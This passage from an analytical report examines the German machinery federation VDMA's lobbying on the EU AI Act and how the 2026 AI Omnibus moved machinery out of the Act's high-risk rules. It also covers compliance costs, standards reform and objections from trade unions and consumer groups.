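Under the AI demand, the assessment rules would not have applied before January 2029 if the guide came out on its target date of 20 January 2027. Without compulsory outside assessment, these systems would not have met one of the two conditions for being high-risk under the AI Act, so a delay in machinery law could have suspended the AI Act's duties as well. But the group had good reason to want an early answer on the definition. Safety functions are part of a machine's basic design, and a maker who learns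 late that a system needs assessment by a notified body may have to change the architecture.

### What compliance would cost

Industry groups also cited the cost of compliance. ZVEI said that the conformity assessment of an AI product can cost over €300,000, and attributed the figure to a Commission study. DigitalEurope, citing a study from March 2025, put the cost for a small firm at up to €600,000 in the first year. The second figure does not confirm the first, because it covers a company's costs over a year rather than one procedure for a product. Both figures describe expensive cases rather than typical ones.

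Neither figure shows the cost of double regulation, which is the additional cost of the AI Act for a company that already pays for a risk assessment, technical documentation and, in some cases, a notified body under machinery law. The European Commission maintains that companies can add AI risks to their existing risk and quality systems to avoid any duplication. In June 2025 ZVEI had already described a difficulty with this, using the example of medical devices. Their makers have a harmonised standard for risk management but must still work out where the AI Act requires more, which takes time even if they end up with a single set of documents.

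ZVEI's objection is persuasive, but the cost it describes should fall once standards explain how the two sets of requirements fit together. Few machine builders also seem to have been affected in 2025, if few machines used AI for safety. More companies would have had to check whether their products were covered, since this was necessary for any company with AI near a safety function.

### Faster standards or later duties

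Late standards are a reason to speed up work on the standards, but do not by themselves show that the duties are excessive. Outside assessment also had some support within industry, as well as from the ETUC. At the expert group's April 2025 meeting, a speaker from Pilz, a German maker of safety technology, asked why manufacturers saw third-party certification as a burden, and said that giving notified bodies a share in the decision was a good safety principle.

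In October and December 2025 the VDMA published five papers on reforming the EU's standardisation law, including *Securing Europe's Competitive Edge on the International Market* (2025). They deal with product standards in general. To speed up standards, the VDMA wanted a nine-month limit on drafting and accepting a request for them, which takes the Commission and the standards bodies an average of 1.2 years. It also asked for binding deadlines for the later stages and for funds to help experts from small companies and other under-represented groups attend international meetings.

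Much of the VDMA's criticism was about the consultants who assess draft standards. It said that about 13 of them deal with some 800 machinery standards, and that they often raise objections only after a committee has finished its work. The VDMA wanted them to join the discussion earlier. It also complained that the Commission was inconsistent in using these assessments for most product laws but not for the AI Act, although skipping them was one way JTC 21 hoped to save time.

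The Commission could also write technical specifications itself. The VDMA would accept these only as a temporary fallback, for example when a standard was unduly delayed, and wanted the Commission to repeal them once it had cited a suitable standard. The VDMA worried that nobody outside the Commission could see who drafted them. The concern is fair, but the restriction would limit one of the quicker ways to fill a gap in the standards.

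None of these reforms could have produced the AI standards in time for companies to prepare for August 2027, so a postponement was reasonable. The exemption that ZVEI requested in the same paper needed a separate justification, because whether machinery law already covers the risks of AI does not depend on when the standards are finished.

ZVEI's proposal to tie the deadline to publication also had a drawback. Companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and an open-ended deadline would have given them less reason to do so. The German standards committee for mechanical engineering, which the VDMA funds and staffs, has 3,029 experts from 1,725 companies. A different committee writes the AI Act standards, and there is no evidence that companies would have stalled on purpose, but a fixed date avoids the problem. The EU eventually set one, moving the start of the Article 6(1) duties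 to 2 August 2028, as William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported.

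## The 2026 amendment that moved machinery out of the high-risk rules

Lawmakers used the AI Omnibus to decide whether AI in machines should be under the AI Act's high-risk rules at all, a question that a later deadline did not settle. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It was one of two proposals to simplify EU digital law, according to *Omnibus agreement how the EU AI Act changes*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. The other covered data and cybersecurity.

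### From proposal to law

Industry groups wanted lawmakers to move machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, so that the high-risk requirements would apply to AI in machines mainly through machinery law. The VDMA welcomed an initiative in the European Parliament to avoid double regulation as a step in the right direction. Cyprus, which held the Council's presidency, proposed a compromise that kept machinery in Section A but would have let the Commission limit the AI Act's application where a product law already had similar requirements for AI.

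At the Hannover Messe industrial trade fair in April 2026, business owners appealed in large numbers to the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, to stop new regulation, according to the fair's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026), citing the business weekly *WirtschaftsWoche*. Merz promised to push for lighter rules and "where possible, to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", Bracy reported in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Hartmut Rauen, the VDMA's deputy executive director, said this came "at exactly the right time" and called the Omnibus the last chance to avert double regulation for AI in machinery.

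Other federations were pressing for the same relief. The BDI wanted to exclude applications that machinery law already covers from the AI Act entirely. DigitalEurope led a joint letter that proposed the move to Section B, among other things, and more than 50 European and national associations signed it. DigitalEurope's press release on the deal, *AI omnibus* (2026), does not list the signatories, so it is unclear whether the VDMA was one of them.

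Köver (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that talks broke down at the end of April over high-risk AI in products that sector laws already covered. Negotiators had little time, because the first high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August. They reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for AI that is high-risk because of its use, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products.

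### What the VDMA asked for in April

On 22 April 2026, about two weeks before the deal, the VDMA sent the German labour and economy ministries a four-page paper on the presidency's compromise. Its main demand was to move machinery to Section B. Although the VDMA had complained about the Act since 2021, it recommended keeping the original Act if lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification, because a "halfway solution" might do more harm than good and create more confusion. It said the negotiators had burdened the simple solution with complicated new provisions.

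The paper also commented on the compromise in case the move failed. The table compares its requests with the final law.

| VDMA request | Final law |
|---|---|
| Move machinery to Section B | Met. |
| Ideally, merge the two sections and treat every product law as in Section B | Not met. Eleven laws remain in Section A. |
| Use delegated acts, not implementing acts, to limit overlaps | Met in Article 2(13), but only for Section A products. |
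| Give more specific product laws automatic priority over the AI Act | Not met. The Commission must first adopt a delegated act. |
| Add no wording on changes to essential health and safety requirements | Not met. The Commission must add requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation. |
| Keep the maker's choice of assessment procedure | Largely met in Article 43(3) and recital 20, but only for Section A products. |
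| Narrow "safety component" with a clause from machinery law | Not met. Lawmakers narrowed the term in other ways. |

Because machinery has left Section A, the provisions on delegated acts and the choice of procedure no longer apply to it. They matter to the VDMA mainly for members that make other products, such as pressure equipment.

The VDMA preferred delegated acts because Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's delegated acts by objecting to them. It wrote that the Council would have only "very limited stopping power" over implementing acts. The argument suited its readers, since German ministries help decide how Germany votes in the Council.

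The VDMA preferred a rule that needed no further legal acts, and proposed copying one from Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act would then give way wherever a more specific product law wholly or partly covered the same risk. This would have been simpler, but a product law can cover a risk and still protect people less well than the AI Act would. The final Article 2(13) sets a stricter test: the product law must provide equivalent or higher protection, the overall level of protection must not fall, and the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it is limiting.

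The VDMA's clause on safety components would have had a limited effect because it narrowed only one part of the AI Act's definition. A component would have had a safety function only if the product could work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place. The VDMA's draft kept the other part of the definition, which covers any component whose failure endangers people. A driverless transport vehicle, for example, cannot work without the system that detects people in its path. That system might have lost its safety function in the legal sense, but it would still have been a safety component because its failure endangers people.

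The passage on health and safety requirements is harder to interpret. The VDMA opposed adding wording on changes to these requirements and pointed lawmakers to Article 8 and Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, probably meaning that the existing requirements were enough. Lawmakers used the same two provisions to order new requirements.

The VDMA therefore got its main request, but this does not show that it caused the result. ZVEI had already proposed the same move in June 2025, and the DigitalEurope letter and Merz's intervention added pressure independent of the VDMA's paper. Accounts from both sides agree that industry as a whole had influence, but neither singles out the VDMA. BDI's *AI Act Omnibus* claimed that further changes, including those to definitions and assessment procedures, "directly reflect input from industrial stakeholders". The trade unionists who later criticised the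 deal blamed sustained lobbying by "sections of the machinery industry".

### What the move changed

Only a few parts of the AI Act still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, including Article 6(1), which defines what is high-risk, and a provision on testing. The Act's duties on data, records, human oversight and similar matters no longer apply directly, and neither do its fines.

In exchange, the Commission must write AI requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

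Machinery is therefore in a stricter version of Section B. For tractors and the other original Section B products, the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account, and it has no deadline. DigitalEurope claims the deal saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year, but that figure excludes the cost of the new machinery requirements, which nobody can yet estimate.

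Leaving Section A also has disadvantages for machine builders:

- **Real-world testing.** Makers of Section A products can test high-risk AI in real conditions under the AI Act itself. Machine builders can do so only where a member state has chosen to allow it and has set up a framework.
- **Regulatory sandboxes.** These schemes let firms develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. They are open to high-risk AI in machinery only in so far as machinery law has taken over the AI Act's requirements. The VDMA's policy programme for 2026 calls for more cross-border test environments.
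- **Models already on sale.** A maker of a Section A product may go on selling an unchanged model without meeting the new duties if at least one unit was on the market before they began. Machine builders will probably depend on the Commission to include a similar rule in the delegated act.

It is not clear whether the VDMA regarded this as the simplification it wanted or as a halfway solution. It has elements of both, since machine builders will eventually deal with one law instead of two but do not yet know what that law will require. Other associations welcomed the direction but wanted more. *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), from the digital association Bitkom, called the deal a good signal for industrial AI that fell short of what was possible and necessary. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) also reported a mix of relief over the deadlines and disappointment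 over industrial AI.

### The robot arm under the new rules

The learning camera on the sorting robot still meets both conditions of Article 6(1), so it is still a high-risk AI system. The BDI wrote that AI under the Machinery Regulation will no longer automatically count as high-risk. This is misleading, because the amendment changed only the consequences of that classification.

The Omnibus does not change the notified body's examination of the camera system under the Machinery Regulation. But instead of meeting the AI Act's duties from August 2027, the maker has until 2 August 2028 at the latest to meet the new requirements in the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, the maker must still deal with the AI's risks. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state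 of science and technology to avoid liability.

If the camera's model stays fixed after delivery, the camera may belong in Part B of the machinery list. It would then be high-risk only if the Commission is right that AI safety components in Part B products are high-risk too. The Omnibus makes the Commission's reading more plausible, because recital 20 and the amended Article 43(3) are written on the assumption that high-risk AI can be part of a product whose maker may choose self-assessment.

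Those provisions cover only Section A, but the question still matters for machinery because the new requirements will apply to whatever Article 6(1) classes as high-risk. If the Commission keeps its reading, the maker of the fixed camera will have to meet them too, and it can avoid a notified body only if it has standards that cover them. The Omnibus lets makers use the AI Act's standards for this until the Commission has cited machinery standards for AI.

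The software that predicts bearing wear is still not high-risk on the sorting robot. Whether it is high-risk on a lift for servicing vehicles depends on two new paragraphs of Article 6. The first excludes AI that makers use solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience. The second overrides that exclusion for any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Software that monitors a part whose failure could drop a car on a mechanic would therefore be high-risk. The status of software that only protects the lift from damage is less clear, because the definition of a safety component still covers danger to property but the second paragraph does not.

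### Is there a loophole?

The VDMA argued that the move would leave no gap. Rauen said lawmakers could simplify the rules for industrial AI "without creating regulatory loopholes", since machine safety law was already strict and covered the use of AI. He said this before the deal, so he was not responding to the specific objections that followed.

Ståhl and Romani of the ETUC made the unions' case in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026). They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. The driver stops just in time, but nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. In their view, the Omnibus leaves such systems without AI-specific safeguards for up to two years, and the Commission might then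 transfer a weaker version of the rules.

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties to August 2028 for all products, so the delay does not come from the move. Learning safety systems in lifts and toys have no such duties before then either. But machinery's duties could be delayed further, because they depend on the Commission adopting the delegated act, while those for Section A products start automatically. After adoption, Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this by two more. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would therefore have to adopt the act by about the beginning of April 2028. Manufacturers also need time to redesign products before the rules apply. Ståhl and Romani wrote in August 2026 that the Commission had launched the process. They wanted it to finish well before the deadline, publish a timetable and involve unions and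 safety experts.

Using AI Act standards in the meantime does not remove this risk. As the two trade unionists point out, a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. Until the delegated act applies, the Machinery Regulation has no set of AI requirements that those standards could help manufacturers meet.

Both sides are partly right about the content of the rules. Ståhl and Romani slightly overstate their case when they write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent obligations specific to AI, since it already has rules on evolving behaviour. But it lacks the AI Act's duties on training data, which matter if a camera system was trained on too few images of people in poor light or partly behind boxes. Lawmakers chose the route the VDMA wanted, but by ordering the Commission to add such requirements, they effectively accepted that the existing machinery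 rules were not enough.

One protection for workers may not return. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The Commission does not have to carry this requirement over, and it would be difficult to fit into a regulation on how companies design and build machines.

Ståhl and Romani also argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The Omnibus gives them some support. Lawmakers wrote in recital 37 that the Act's requirements complement product law "without duplicating them", and in recital 42, on machinery, only that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps". Neither recital contains evidence of how much duplicate work machine builders would have had.

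BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected that the exemption weakens protection against machines that could injure people if their AI fails. The Machinery Regulation covers consumer products such as chainsaws as well as factory equipment. Köver reported that BEUC also feared the Commission could use the new delegated acts as a back door for further deregulation. In the final text, the Commission can limit particular requirements only where another law protects people at least as well, but the Commission makes that comparison itself. Its decision stands unless Parliament or the Council objects.

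### Does regulation hold back industrial AI?

Besides objecting to double regulation, the VDMA argued that the AI Act was delaying the spread of AI in industry. Its own survey data suggest that the Act was not the main obstacle. In its policy programme for 2026, the VDMA reported that more than 90 percent of 195 companies wanted to introduce AI in their processes, products or services by 2028. The biggest hurdle was a shortage of qualified staff, named by 45 percent of 144 companies. The Act may still have slowed adoption, since a firm can lack both staff and legal certainty, but moving machinery to Section B does not address the staff shortage. According to Hannover Messe, *WirtschaftsWoche* raised a similar doubt when it asked whether the deal was a breakthrough or merely the end of a convenient excuse.

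The VDMA expects AI to take on a larger role in machines. Metrology News' *Laying the Groundwork for Industrial AI Leadership in Europe* summarises a position paper in which the federation asked for an "innovation-friendly implementation" of the AI Act and a European robotics strategy. The VDMA considers humanoid robots the most advanced form of industrial AI and expects people to use them in factories, hospitals, homes and farming. Such robots learn and move among people who have no safety training. If the VDMA is right about these robots, the requirements the Commission is now preparing will affect many more machine builders than the few that seemed to use AI for safety in 2025.
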